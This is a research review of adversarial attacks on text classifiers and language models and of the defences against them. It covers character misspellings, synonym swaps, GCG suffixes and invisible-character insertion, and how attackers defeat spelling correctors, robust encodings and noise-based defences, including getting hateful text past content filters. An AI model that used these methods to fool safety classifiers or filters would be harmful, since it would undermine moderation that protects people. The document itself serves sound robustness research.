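Few studies have asked people to judge character-level attacks. Dyrmishi and colleagues, in their survey of earlier evaluations, list three human judges for HotFlip and none for DeepWordBug. TextBugger's evaluation had 297 participants, but they assessed naturalness only for individual words. Dyrmishi and colleagues left character edits out of their own experiment because readers notice them easily and spelling or grammar checks can reverse them.

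Misspellings seem to preserve labels better than word substitutions, since DeepWordBug changed fewer MultiNLI labels than the other attacks in Gupta and colleagues' tests. But changing one letter can produce another real word. Turning "work" into "wok" is probably harmless because the rest of the sentence reveals the typo. Changing "not" to "now" is more serious, and changing one digit of a price or date can make a true hypothesis false. Charmer permits such edits, so the smallest edits don't necessarily preserve MultiNLI labels best.

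Visible typos don't always make readers suspect an attack, because people make typos too. For *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (2025), Tonni, Faustini and Dras collected 3,715 ratings of original and altered MR sentences. Readers used a scale from 1 (very confident that a person had written the sentence without computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer had altered it).

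| Text | Average score | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.05 | 17% |
| GeneticAttack (words) | 2.23 | 21% |
| TextFooler (words) | 2.24 | 21% |
| Pruthi and colleagues' attack (characters) | 2.55 | 30% |
| BAE (words) | 2.68 | 35% |

The misspelt sentences looked more suspicious than TextFooler's, but they didn't differ significantly from BAE's. Changing "graced" to "gaced" may look like careless typing, whereas a badly chosen word can look like a mistake no person would make. Readers also disagreed considerably. Of the 315 sentences that three people rated, only 43 got the same score from all three.

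Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey were more suspicious, classifying 60.3% of altered texts as computer-altered, compared with 21.4% of originals. They had to choose between "written by a human" and "computer-altered", while readers in the newer study could express doubt. If every score above 1 counts as suspicion, the newer figures become 71% for altered texts and 61% for originals. The studies also differ on which attack looks worse, with Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants suspecting TextFooler's texts more often than BAE's. Participants in both studies had been told that a computer had altered some texts, so people reading ordinary reviews would probably notice less.

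An attacker can also make altered text less suspicious. Tonni and colleagues trained a model to predict readers' suspicion scores and made TextFooler reject sentences with a predicted score above 2.5. Of 23 altered sentences that had looked particularly suspicious, most readers preferred the new version of 18. The test was small, and the predictions correlated only moderately with people's ratings (0.52). Standard measures of similarity to the original had almost no correlation with suspicion, so the usual similarity limits on an attack do little to control it.

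### When an attacker can ignore appearances

Someone trying to get an insult past a content filter needs readers to understand it, but doesn't need them to think the text is unaltered. Tonni and colleagues attribute this reply to Yangyi Chen and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that adversarial text need not be imperceptible. Morris and colleagues give a similar case, the distribution of illegal PDFs, whose readers may know that someone altered them and not care. Obvious misspellings suit both purposes well. If only software processes the text, there may be no reader to become suspicious.

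This reply justifies ignoring odd spelling and awkward wording, but not changes in meaning. Hate speech that no longer reads as hateful has failed, even if it gets past the filter. A pirated document is useless if the substitutions change its meaning. Attacks such as BAE, which often obscure the sentiment of a review, would therefore be poor tools even for an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed.

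Other attackers need their text to look genuine to readers. A phishing email must evade the spam filter and then persuade its recipient, and security courses teach people to look for errors. A plagiarised paper has to remain grammatical, as Morris and colleagues point out. Fake reviews must convince readers too, although a typo or two would do little harm. For these uses, success rates that ignore readers' suspicion overstate the threat, and word substitutions as careful as TextFooler's better ones may be more useful than misspellings that fool the classifier more often.

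Altering IMDB reviews resembles writing fake ones, so it makes sense to ask whether the altered reviews look natural. MultiNLI has no such obvious attacker. Researchers use it mainly to test whether a model can follow what two sentences claim, and an awkward sentence can still test that if its correct label is certain. But the labels are less certain on MultiNLI than on IMDB, so human relabelling matters more for interpreting its low accuracy figures than stricter rules about style.

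## Which defences restore accuracy, and against which kind of attack?

The simplest defence against misspellings is to correct them before the text reaches the classifier. In 2019, Pruthi and colleagues proposed a corrector, a recurrent network that reads the characters of each word and predicts the word the writer intended. The classifier needs no retraining. A corrector can also change correct words, which reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary text. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested the corrector in 2024 on SST-2, a benchmark of short film-review sentences, it lowered BERT's clean accuracy from 92.4% to 88.5%.

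Erik Jones and colleagues proposed a second defence, robust encodings, in 2020. It groups words with their likely misspellings and gives every member of a group the same code. *MockingBERT* (Jezabek and Singh, 2022) explains that this code is the most frequent word in the group. If every misspelling the attacker may use has the same code as the original word, the classifier receives the same input before and after the attack, so its prediction cannot change.

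This protection lowers accuracy on unattacked text because some real words share a code. Changing one inner letter turns "lovely" into "lonely", so a perfectly stable encoding would have to treat the two words as one. Jones and colleagues therefore offer a version with smaller groups, which gives up some stability to keep more words distinct. Even with that version, accuracy on unattacked SST-2 text was only 83.9%.

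### What happens when the attacker breaks the rules

Pruthi et al. and Jones et al. tested their defences against attackers who followed the strict editing rules described earlier, such as not changing a word's first or last letter. Abad Rocamora et al. attacked both defences with Charmer, first under those rules and then without them.

| Defence on SST-2 | Clean accuracy | Attack success with the rules | Attack success without the rules |
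|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Spelling corrector | 88.5% | 70.3% | 100% |
| Robust encodings | 83.9% | 0.96% | 100% |

When Charmer had to follow the rules, BERT kept about 83% accuracy with robust encodings, 26% with the corrector and 3% with no defence. The corrector was therefore fairly weak even against the kind of attacker it was designed for, when that attacker searched as thoroughly as Charmer does. Without the rules, Charmer needed an average of 1.28 edits to get past the corrector and 1.47 to fool the undefended classifier. A corrector can apparently make an attack easier, perhaps because it sometimes changes a harmless typo into the wrong word.

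Abad Rocamora and colleagues then dropped one rule at a time and kept the other four.

| Rule dropped | Success against the corrector | Success against robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 0.96% |
| Leave words under four characters alone | 74.6% | 0.96% |
| Edit each word only once | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| Keep the last letter | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| Keep the first letter | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| Use only lower-case English letters | 99.2% | 98.1% |

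Dropping the rules about short words and repeated edits hardly mattered, but dropping any one of the other three defeated both defences on most sentences. Robust encodings fail suddenly because they protect only against the misspellings in their groups. A word with a new first letter or a punctuation mark inside it usually belongs to no group, or to the wrong one.

The rules have the reasonable purpose of keeping every word legible, since people read words with scrambled inner letters quite easily. Abad Rocamora and colleagues reply that an attacker can make one word unreadable if the sentence keeps its meaning. Their argument is convincing for film reviews. It also settles most of the disagreement about spell-checkers. They can remove many typos, but an attacker who knows which ones they handle can choose others.

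### Replacing the tokenizer

Jezabek and Singh tried to avoid the loss of clean accuracy by not committing to a single corrected word. Their system, MockingBERT, replaces the tokenizer and first layer of an already trained BERT or RoBERTa classifier and leaves the rest unchanged. It reads text character by character with a recurrent network. At each character, it estimates whether a word piece ends there and, if so, which vector the piece should have.

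To train it, they ran 64,000 sentences from books through the ordinary tokenizer and recorded the pieces and their vectors. They then misspelt the sentences and trained the network to produce the vectors of the correctly spelt versions. An ambiguous misspelling can receive a vector between those of two words, and the classifier's later layers can then use the surrounding words to choose between them.

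They tested it with a cheap attack that decides which words to misspell before it queries the model. For each word it computes

score(w) = log [P(w | positive reviews) / P(w | negative reviews)],

and it starts with the words most typical of the predicted label. It may misspell up to ten words and try four misspellings of each, so it uses at most 40 queries. One version also splits words with a space or joins neighbouring words. The table gives BERT's accuracy on 500 texts from each benchmark.

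| Classifier | IMDB: clean | IMDB: letters only | IMDB: letters and spaces | SST-2: clean | SST-2: letters only | SST-2: letters and spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.0% | 60.6% | 58.6% | 91.4% | 42.2% | 38.8% |
| Robust encodings | 78.6% | 72.0% | 53.8% | 75.8% | 72.6% | 33.8% |
| MockingBERT | 86.8% | 70.6% | 69.0% | 86.2% | 57.0% | 56.8% |

Robust encodings again worked well against inner-letter edits but did worse than no defence when the attacker could also add and remove spaces. MockingBERT raised accuracy on IMDB by about ten points under both attacks and lowered clean accuracy by only about one point. On SST-2 it lowered clean accuracy by five points and raised accuracy under attack by 15 to 18. Robust encodings had a much lower clean accuracy on SST-2 here than in the Charmer experiments (75.8% against 83.9%), so how researchers train this defence must matter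 a good deal.

MockingBERT's protection comes from the misspelt training sentences. Without them, it was slightly less accurate than ordinary BERT under attack. But fine-tuning ordinary BERT on randomly misspelt reviews didn't help, and its accuracy under the letters-only attack fell from 60.6% to 53.6%. The network that reads characters seems to benefit more from misspelt examples than a classifier that reads only fragments of words, though with 500 reviews the margin of error is about four points.

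MockingBERT is probably less robust than these figures suggest. The same attack reduced undefended BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 26.6% when allowed to misspell 40 words, but Jezabek and Singh tested the defended classifiers only with the ten-word limit. A search like Charmer's, with thousands of queries and no restriction on first letters, could reduce accuracy much further. Jezabek and Singh built versions of MockingBERT for BERT and RoBERTa, and suggest that a version for XLNet would need some changes to suit its tokenizer.

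### Training on attacked texts

Adversarial training shows the classifier attacked texts with their original labels while it is still learning. In its basic form it looks for weights θ that minimise the average of

L(θ, x, y) + α · L(θ, A(θ, x, y), y),

where L is the loss, x a training text, y its label and A(θ, x, y) the text an attacker makes from x by attacking the current classifier. The constant α sets how much the attacked texts count. The attack has to run again and again as the weights change, so a slow attack makes training very expensive.

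Abad Rocamora and colleagues used a variant called TRADES, which also penalises the classifier for giving different predictions for a text and its attacked version. They trained BERT on SST-2 from five random starting points, once with Charmer limited to a single character edit and once with TextGrad, a gradient-based word-level attack. They then attacked the trained classifiers with single character edits and with TextFooler.

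| Training | Clean accuracy | Success, one character edit | Success, TextFooler | Accuracy left, characters | Accuracy left, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4% | 64.0% | 95.2% | 33% | 4% |
| On character edits | 87.2% | 20.3% | 95.2% | 69% | 4% |
| On word replacements | 80.9% | 67.3% | 71.4% | 26% | 23% |

The last two columns are calculated from the others using the usual formula. Training on character edits doubled accuracy under character-level attacks but had no effect on accuracy under TextFooler. Training on word replacements produced a smaller improvement under word-level attacks and none under character-level attacks, and it lowered clean accuracy by more than 11 points.

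Abad Rocamora and colleagues claim that word-level training makes a classifier weaker against character edits. The evidence is thin, because the attack success rate rose by 3.3 points, while the standard deviation across the five training runs was 4.9. They also describe the effect of character-level training on clean accuracy as minimal, although accuracy fell by five points. Some of that loss may have another cause, because the ordinary classifier's 92.4% comes from a ready-made TextAttack model, whereas the defended classifiers had a single pass through the training data.

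The lack of protection across levels makes sense because training on misspellings teaches the classifier to handle odd word fragments, which synonyms don't produce. The test was also hard, since TextFooler can replace any number of words. When an attack succeeds 95% of the time, a defence could double the number of words it must replace without changing the success rate.

An earlier experiment did find some protection across levels. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether training a classifier on faster attacks protects it against slower ones. For text, they used DeepWordBug, which takes 0.15 seconds per example, and TextFooler, which takes 0.7 seconds. Training on DeepWordBug's misspellings gave limited protection against TextFooler, and generating more of them did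 not overcome this limit.

To explain this, Dyrmishi and colleagues measured how far and in which direction each attack moves a text's vector in the classifier's last layer. They divided this distance by the distance to the nearest genuine text that the classifier correctly gives the target label. The two text attacks moved texts in similar directions and about equally far. In malware detection, where training on the attacks that take less computation gave no useful protection, those attacks moved the examples much less than the others did, and in different directions.

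Two differences between the studies could account for their results. First, DeepWordBug may misspell many influential words in one text, which removes much of the same evidence that TextFooler removes by replacing those words. Training on such texts could make a classifier base its decision on more words. Charmer's training texts contained one changed character each, so they would have little of this effect. Second, the studies use different measures. Dyrmishi and colleagues report the share of TextFooler's examples that the hardened classifier gets right, which can overstate a defence if the attacker made the examples against an earlier version. Nobody appears to have repeated the Charmer experiment with several edits per training text, which would show which explanation is right.

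### Word-level training on IMDB

Adversarial training against one attack carries over better to other attacks of the same kind, at least on long reviews. In 2021, *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* used A2T, a fast word-level attack, to train BERT and RoBERTa. A2T ranks all the words with one forward and one backward pass instead of one query per word, and it checks similarity with a smaller network than TextFooler uses. It took about 100 minutes to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, while TextFooler took 288. Each classifier trained for one pass on the original data, then for three more with attacked versions of a fifth of the texts added. Attacking more than a fifth of the texts did not make BERT more robust.

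The table shows how often four other word-level attacks, none of them used in training, succeeded on IMDB before and after.

| Attack | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 95.2% → 82.4% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 96.6% → 84.4% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 65.5% → 56.8% |
| Particle swarm | 43.8% → 16.5% | 34.8% → 12.9% |

BERT's accuracy under TextFooler rose from about 14% to 32%, and RoBERTa's from about 5% to 17%. Clean accuracy also rose slightly, from 94.0% to 94.5% for BERT and from 95.3% to 95.6% for RoBERTa. Word-level training therefore doesn't always reduce clean accuracy, although it had lowered it by 11 points on SST-2. A2T uses only fairly close substitutes, and replacing one word has less effect on a long review than on a short sentence.

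On short texts, A2T training gives little protection against TextFooler and PWWS. On MR, it reduced TextFooler's success rate against BERT only from 91.6% to 90.6%. On SNLI, the entailment benchmark closest to MultiNLI among those tested, it reduced A2T's own success rate from 53.3% to 15.6%, but TextFooler's only from 97.5% to 92.2% and PWWS's from 98.5% to 97.5%. The classifier became more resistant to close synonyms but still failed against nearly all attacks with looser rules. Some resistance to TextFooler would be undesirable, because the attack often changes the correct label of an entailment pair, and a classifier trained to ignore such changes would make more real mistakes.

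The source of the substitute words used in adversarial training also matters. A version of A2T that takes them from a masked language model lowered clean accuracy on all four benchmarks. On IMDB, it protected RoBERTa against TextFooler better than the original A2T did (72.9% attack success) but left BERT slightly more vulnerable than ordinary training did (88.2%). Many of its substitutes probably change the text's meaning, in which case keeping the original labels teaches the classifier errors.

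### Ready-made examples overstate a defence

A defence can look excellent if researchers test it on examples that someone made earlier against a different classifier. Mein, Hartman and Morris (2020), in *FireBERT*, tested three defences against TextFooler on both IMDB and MultiNLI, and their results show how large this effect is. All three defences work with variants of a text in which the important words have changed:

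- FACT adds reworded texts to the training data. It takes the new words from the same table of word vectors as TextFooler, but picks them at random instead of searching for harmful ones.
- FuSE rewords each incoming text several times and combines the classifier's predictions for all the versions.
- FIVE also combines several predictions, but it adds random noise to the vector of the most important word instead of replacing the word.

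Mein and colleagues first ran TextFooler against a published BERT classifier. They then gave the altered texts to the defended classifiers and to an undefended BERT that they had fine-tuned again on the original data.

| Classifier | MultiNLI: clean | MultiNLI: ready-made examples | IMDB: clean | IMDB: ready-made examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published BERT | 84.3% | 2.9% | 90.6% | 0.2% |
| BERT, fine-tuned again | 83.3% | 50.1% | 90.5% | 82.7% |
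| FACT | 82.7% | 80.0% | 90.0% | 87.2% |
| FIVE | 75.7% | 63.2% | 88.4% | 62.0% |
| FuSE | 72.5% | 59.1% | 51.8% | 77.8% |

On IMDB, FACT adds only 4.5 points of accuracy beyond fine-tuning again without any defence. Accuracy rises from almost zero to 82.7% with fine-tuning alone and to 87.2% with FACT. On MultiNLI, the defence accounts for 30 of 77 points, which is a real improvement. FuSE did no better than guessing on unaltered IMDB reviews, and Mein and colleagues could not explain why.

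They also let TextFooler attack the defended classifiers directly, though only on 1,000 MultiNLI pairs.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Published BERT | 85.1% | 12.7% |
| FACT | 82.0% | 31.6% |
| FIVE | 77.7% | 46.3% |
| FIVE and FACT together | 74.3% | 54.5% |
| FuSE | 49.9% | 27.6% |

FACT's accuracy is 80.0% on the ready-made examples and 31.6% when the attacker can search again. It is ahead of FIVE on the ready-made examples but behind it when the attacker can search again. A2T shows the same pattern on IMDB, where BERT with A2T training classified 94.0% of ready-made TextFooler examples correctly, but a new TextFooler attack overturned two thirds of its correct predictions.

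The 54.5% for FIVE and FACT together is a large recovery for MultiNLI, but the combination lowers accuracy on clean text by 11 points and runs the classifier several times per input. The recovery may not hold against a better attacker. FIVE adds fresh noise for every query, so the same text gets a slightly different score each time, and TextFooler, which compares scores to choose its next edit, can easily choose the wrong one. An attacker who repeated each query and averaged the scores would remove much of that noise. Mein and colleagues did not test this approach or any character-level attack.

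### Changing how the transformer combines words

Adversarial training usually needs a new training run for each classifier, and sometimes for each attack. In 2024, Hou and colleagues proposed a defence that works on a finished classifier. In a transformer's attention layers, each output vector z is a weighted average of the tokens' vectors, z = Σ aⱼvⱼ. This average is also the point that minimises

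Σ aⱼ ‖vⱼ − z‖².

Squaring the distances gives any token far from the others a large influence on the result, just as one extreme value can shift an ordinary average. Attacks on IMDB reviews tended to move important tokens away from the layer's original output, so altered words could pull the result towards themselves.

The defence, ProTransformer, replaces the square with a penalty that stops growing at a distance γ. It computes the new average in a few steps, each time multiplying the attention weight of token j by

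wⱼ = max(1/‖vⱼ − z‖ − 1/γ, 0)

and rescaling the weights to sum to one. With γ = 4, a token at distance 1 gets a factor of 0.75, a token at distance 2 gets 0.25, and a token at distance 4 or more drops out completely. Hou and colleagues compared this method with several kinds of adversarial training for BERT on IMDB.

| Defence | Clean | DeepWordBug (characters) | TextFooler (words) | PWWS (words) | TextBugger (both) |
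|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 32.8% | 11.8% | 26.4% | 11.3% |
| MixADA | 91.9% | 33.4% | 16.7% | 30.0% | 11.8% |
| PGD | 93.2% | 32.0% | 26.2% | 27.2% | 17.4% |
| FreeLB | 93.0% | 40.9% | 25.1% | 42.0% | 19.9% |
| TA-VAT | 93.0% | 34.7% | 28.5% | 35.1% | 27.3% |
| Training on the attack being tested | 93.2% | 37.7% | 33.6% | 28.7% | 31.8% |
| ProTransformer | 93.5% | 55.5% | 22.1% | 56.3% | 44.6% |
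| ProTransformer and training on the attack | 93.6% | 60.8% | 42.0% | 61.0% | 55.3% |

PGD, FreeLB and TA-VAT shift the word vectors during training in the direction that most increases the loss, instead of editing the training text. This is much faster than searching for replacement words. MixADA combines adversarial training with blends of pairs of training examples. These methods usually helped more against TextFooler, a word-level attack, than against DeepWordBug, a character-level one, and PGD didn't help against DeepWordBug at all. FreeLB raised accuracy by 8 to 16 points under every attack, so training without character or word edits can give modest protection against both kinds of attack.

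Training on DeepWordBug's examples raised accuracy under that attack by only five points, far less than the gain on SST-2 from training on Charmer's edits. Hou and colleagues added 1,000 attacked texts per pass through the data. DeepWordBug also misspells words more or less at random, so the same fragments may rarely recur in training.

ProTransformer did best against character-level attacks, PWWS and TextBugger, and it needed no training and did not reduce accuracy on clean text. It was less effective against TextFooler, possibly because TextFooler picks substitutes whose vectors lie close to the original word's, which leaves fewer extreme tokens for the defence to discount. The ProTransformer row mixes results from different settings, but a single setting with five averaging steps does as well or nearly as well, with accuracy of 63.3% under DeepWordBug, 22.1% under TextFooler, 56.1% under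 PWWS and 44.6% under TextBugger. On AG News, BERT took 6.1 milliseconds per text without the defence and 19.9 with five steps.

The last row needs more caution because each of its four classifiers was trained only on the attack it was then tested against. A classifier in use may face any attack, and the row doesn't show how one trained on TextFooler would do against DeepWordBug.

Hou and colleagues did not test on MultiNLI. Their closest benchmark is RTE, a small entailment test with two labels. They report that ProTransformer raised DistilBERT's accuracy on RTE under TextFooler from 7.9% to 28.2%, while clean accuracy rose from 62.5% to 63.3%. Another of their tables shows that the two improved figures come from different settings. With γ = 0.4, accuracy under attack is 28.2% but clean accuracy is 56.0%, and with γ = 0.2, clean accuracy is 63.3% but accuracy under attack is only 9.4%. The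 larger gain under attack therefore comes with a 6.5-point loss in clean accuracy, which is considerable for a classifier that was already not far above guessing.

### Detecting altered texts

A detector rejects inputs that look altered, without changing the classifier. Detection research, including the work on RTD-Guard, has concentrated on replaced words and left misspellings to spelling correctors. The Charmer results suggest that these correctors are not a reliable defence, since an attacker who ignores the usual rules gets past one every time.

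Detectors also need testing against an attacker who knows about them. TextFooler was still almost half as successful when Wang and colleagues restricted it to texts that their detector accepted. A test on saved adversarial examples cannot measure how well a detector resists such an attacker, as the FireBERT results showed for classifiers.

### What a certificate guarantees

All the results so far come from attacks that someone has tried, and a cleverer attack can overturn them. A certificate is a proof that no permitted edit changes the prediction for a particular text. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and for which such a proof exists. For any fixed set of permitted edits,

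certified accuracy ≤ accuracy under the best possible attack ≤ accuracy under a known attack.

A failed attack leaves the middle figure uncertain, while a certificate puts a floor under it.

If an attacker can make only one character edit, a program can test every possible version of a text. A classifier that labels them all correctly is certified against such edits for that text and the alphabet used. Charmer's one-edit results on SST-2 imply that at most 33% of sentences could be certified for ordinary BERT, compared with at most 69% after training on character edits. With more edits, there are soon too many versions to test.

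Word replacements have the same problem. If each of the 11 words in a hypothesis has five permitted substitutes, there are 6¹¹ − 1, or about 363 million, altered versions. Yang and colleagues' complete tests of up to three replacements on IMDB took so long because they were certificates of this kind.

Interval bound propagation checks all the versions at once. For each word, it records the lowest and highest value of each number across the vectors of the word and its permitted substitutes. It then calculates the range of values that each layer can produce from inputs within those limits. Suppose a layer computes 2x₁ − x₂, where x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The result must lie between 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. If the lowest possible final score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no combination of the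 substitutes can change the prediction.

The boxes also contain many vectors that belong to no word, and the ranges tend to widen from layer to layer. The method can therefore fail to certify a safe text, especially with deep networks such as BERT. Researchers usually train the classifier to keep the ranges narrow, which takes a lot of computation. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* mentions a later method that replaces the box with the smallest convex shape around the substitutes, which excludes some of the vectors that belong to no word. However, that method trains against the worst point in the shape and does not guarantee that the classifier is safe at the others.

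A certificate covers only the edits on its list. One for five synonyms per word gives no assurance against TextFooler's 50 or against typos. Robust encodings provide a certificate of sorts for inner-letter misspellings, since texts with the same codes must get the same label. Charmer broke them by using other characters, which the proof, though still correct, did not cover. On MultiNLI, a certificate for a careless list of synonyms could even guarantee a mistake. If the list lets "girl" replace "kid" and the swap changes the correct label, the certificate proves that the classifier keeps its old answer.

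## Are large language models used as classifiers any harder to fool?

A large language model can classify text without training on the task. The user gives it the text and an instruction, such as to label a review positive or negative. The model answers in words, and a program converts the answer into a label (*From Insight to Exploit*, 2025). Developers can also fine-tune these models, as they do with BERT. Many have billions of parameters, compared with 110 million in the smaller version of BERT, and were trained on far more text, so they might cope better with misspellings and rare synonyms.

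Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested this in 2024 on Llama 2-Chat 7B, a chat model from Meta with seven billion parameters. They placed each text S between two pieces of instruction, P₁ and P₂, and used the probability of each label as the next token as its score:

f(S)_y = P(next token = y | P₁, S, P₂).

The attacker could see these scores but change only S, so attacks designed for BERT worked with little adaptation. Because a model of this size is slow to run, the experiments used only Charmer-Fast, limited to the most influential tokens. The table compares the attack success rates with those for the fine-tuned BERT classifiers.

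| Attack | Kind of edit | SST-2: BERT | SST-2: Llama 2 | QNLI: BERT | QNLI: Llama 2 | RTE: BERT | RTE: Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 81.4% | 50.8% | 71.6% | 49.9% | 65.7% | 51.0% |
| Charmer-Fast | Characters | 100% | 95.5% | 94.7% | 93.5% | 89.6% | 97.1% |
| TextBugger | Both | 68.5% | 41.9% | 75.8% | 58.9% | 74.1% | 79.6% |
| BAE | Words | 66.4% | 60.1% | 40.0% | 47.2% | 64.7% | 66.0% |
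| TextFooler | Words | 95.2% | 85.8% | 80.6% | 64.0% | 79.6% | 86.4% |
| BERT-Attack | Words | 69.6% | 57.9% | 70.2% | 60.3% | 68.0% | 90.8% |

All six attacks succeeded less often against Llama 2 than against BERT on the film-review sentences of SST-2, but five of the six succeeded more often on RTE, an entailment test. The RTE rates are based on only about 200 texts per model, so chance could explain some of these differences, but not BERT-Attack's 23-point increase.

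Llama 2's clearest advantage was against DeepWordBug, whose success rate was 15 to 31 points lower against Llama 2 than against BERT. Llama 2 apparently handles DeepWordBug's largely random typos better than BERT does, but Charmer-Fast's search nearly always finds typos that fool it. The search needed more edits to fool Llama 2, averaging 2.55 on SST-2 compared with 1.74 for BERT.

These results don't isolate the effect of model size, because Llama 2 was prompted while BERT was fine-tuned for each task. Abad Rocamora and colleagues didn't test Llama 2 on IMDB or MultiNLI.

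### The effect of size on IMDB

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned 13 models from three families and attacked them on IMDB with a white-box word-level attack. The attack finds an influential word and lists similar words as replacements. Let v be the gradient of the loss with respect to the text's vector, and let rⱼ be the change in that vector when candidate j replaces the word. The attacker chooses the candidate with the largest value of

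|rⱼ · v| / ‖v‖,

which is how far the replacement moves the text along the line of steepest change in the loss. The attack then repeats this with further words. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 60 million | 84.8% | 12.6% | 84.9% |
| T5 | 220 million | 80.1% | 4.4% | 94.6% |
| T5 | 11 billion | 91.2% | 31.0% | 66.0% |
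| OPT | 125 million | 86.2% | 66.4% | 23.0% |
| OPT | 13 billion | 94.3% | 80.2% | 15.0% |
| Llama | 7 billion | 94.8% | 82.0% | 13.5% |
| Llama | 13 billion | 94.7% | 82.4% | 13.0% |

Model family mattered more than size. The smallest OPT model, about as large as BERT, lost 20 points of accuracy, while a T5 model almost 90 times larger lost 60. Within the OPT family, a hundredfold increase in size reduced the attack's success rate by about a third. The effect of size also varied by task. On SST-2, the success rate against OPT fell to 10.4% at 6.7 billion parameters but rose to 18.5% at 13 billion.

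T5 has an encoder and a decoder, like BART, so its weakness on IMDB might seem to be a bad sign for BART. But the attack succeeded on only 15.3% of AG News texts against the largest T5, a lower rate than against any of the OPT models, so the design can't be the whole explanation. (The accuracy under attack that Yang and colleagues list for that T5 model, 84.7%, is simply 100% minus the success rate. Its clean accuracy of 92.1% implies about 78%.)

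The low attack success rates against Llama may also be partly due to a weak attack. On SST-2, this attack fooled the seven-billion-parameter Llama on 15.3% of texts, whereas TextFooler fooled Llama 2-Chat on 85.8%. Fine-tuning could explain part of that gap, but so could a stricter limit on replacement words or a less thorough search in the first attack.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) covered a wider range of model sizes. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion, on IMDB and several other tasks. Their main attack, GCG, leaves the original text unchanged and adds ten tokens at the end. Like HotFlip, it uses gradients to find promising changes. It then tests them on the model and keeps the best.

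On IMDB, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam detection, it succeeded more often against a Pythia with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made less difference among the Qwen2.5 models. Howe and colleagues conclude that larger models aren't consistently more robust unless developers train them to be. The IMDB result may not apply to attacks that replace or misspell words, because GCG adds distracting text but leaves all the evidence in the review.

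Larger models needed fewer attacked examples during adversarial training, but each example took more computation. In the spam experiments, whenever the defender of a model of a given size doubled their computation, an attacker could maintain a 2% success rate by less than doubling theirs. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders might eventually gain the advantage with sufficiently large models.

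### Why reading scrambled text is not enough

Some large models can read text even when its tokens are disrupted far more than Charmer disrupts them. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, inserted invisible characters after every visible character of an exam question, hoping to stop students from pasting questions into chatbots. With one insertion per character, the word "the" becomes six tokens, three of which are noise.

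The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of maths word problems.

| Model | No insertions | One per character | Three per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning mode | 96.4% | 79.8% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning mode | 95.6% | 57.5% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 93.6% | 10.0% | 1.1% |

Zhuo and colleagues also fed models clean text one character at a time, to separate the effect of broken words from the effect of the noise. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 93.0%, but the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B's fell from 58.9% to 24.0%. Large models can therefore often recover a word from its letters, which BERT seems to do badly.

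Ignoring the noise is harder. Zhuo and colleagues found that some attention heads, which select the tokens a transformer draws on, focused mostly on the real characters. With one insertion per character and its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-30B solved 43.4% of the problems. This rose to 66.0% when the prompt told it to remove the noise first, and to 78.8% when the prompt gave a worked example.

Tao and colleagues found that text-generating models decline at similar rates when words are missing but at different rates when characters change, as do the sentence-embedding models they studied. *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) also reports that large models generally performed better with shuffled tokens than with shuffled or altered characters.

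Zhuo and colleagues inserted noise in a regular pattern and kept every original character in order. When the number of insertions instead varied randomly between zero and two, with the same average of one, Qwen3-30B's accuracy without reasoning fell from 43.4% to 25.8%. An attacker can do even more damage by changing the letters on which the answer depends.

Even good results on irregular noise would be weak evidence of robustness to a directed attack. A noise test estimates the share of permitted edits that cause an error, but a perfect search succeeds if any one of them does. With an alphabet of 60 characters, a text of 200 characters has nearly 24,000 versions that differ by a single edit. A model that classifies 99.9% of them correctly would look almost perfectly robust to random typos, but about 24 versions would still fool it.

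Howe and colleagues' training experiments support this distinction. They trained spam classifiers on texts with random tokens at the end and then attacked them with GCG. The attack success rate on small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, which still left them highly vulnerable, and larger models benefited less. *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (2024) found that typos chosen to mislead Mistral-7B also lowered the accuracy of larger models on reasoning questions.

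### GPT-4o and newer models

Adversarial examples made against smaller classifiers can also fool a large commercial model. In *Precision vs. Perturbation*, Mudryi and Ignatenko (2025) adapted TextFooler and BERT-Attack to Ukrainian and attacked three fine-tuned transformers, two of them versions of RoBERTa, using customer reviews, news headlines and Telegram posts. Ukrainian words change form with their grammatical role, so the attack had to inflect each substitute to fit the sentence. For TextFooler, they replaced word vectors with a synonym dictionary because Ukrainian had no vectors adjusted to identify synonyms.

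The attacks lowered the smaller models' accuracy by up to 40.3 points, using about 112 queries per text. The same altered texts lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 6.9 to 15.0 points, although its prompt included a few labelled examples. A search run directly against GPT-4o would probably lower its accuracy more. Some of the loss may come from substitutions that changed a text's correct label.

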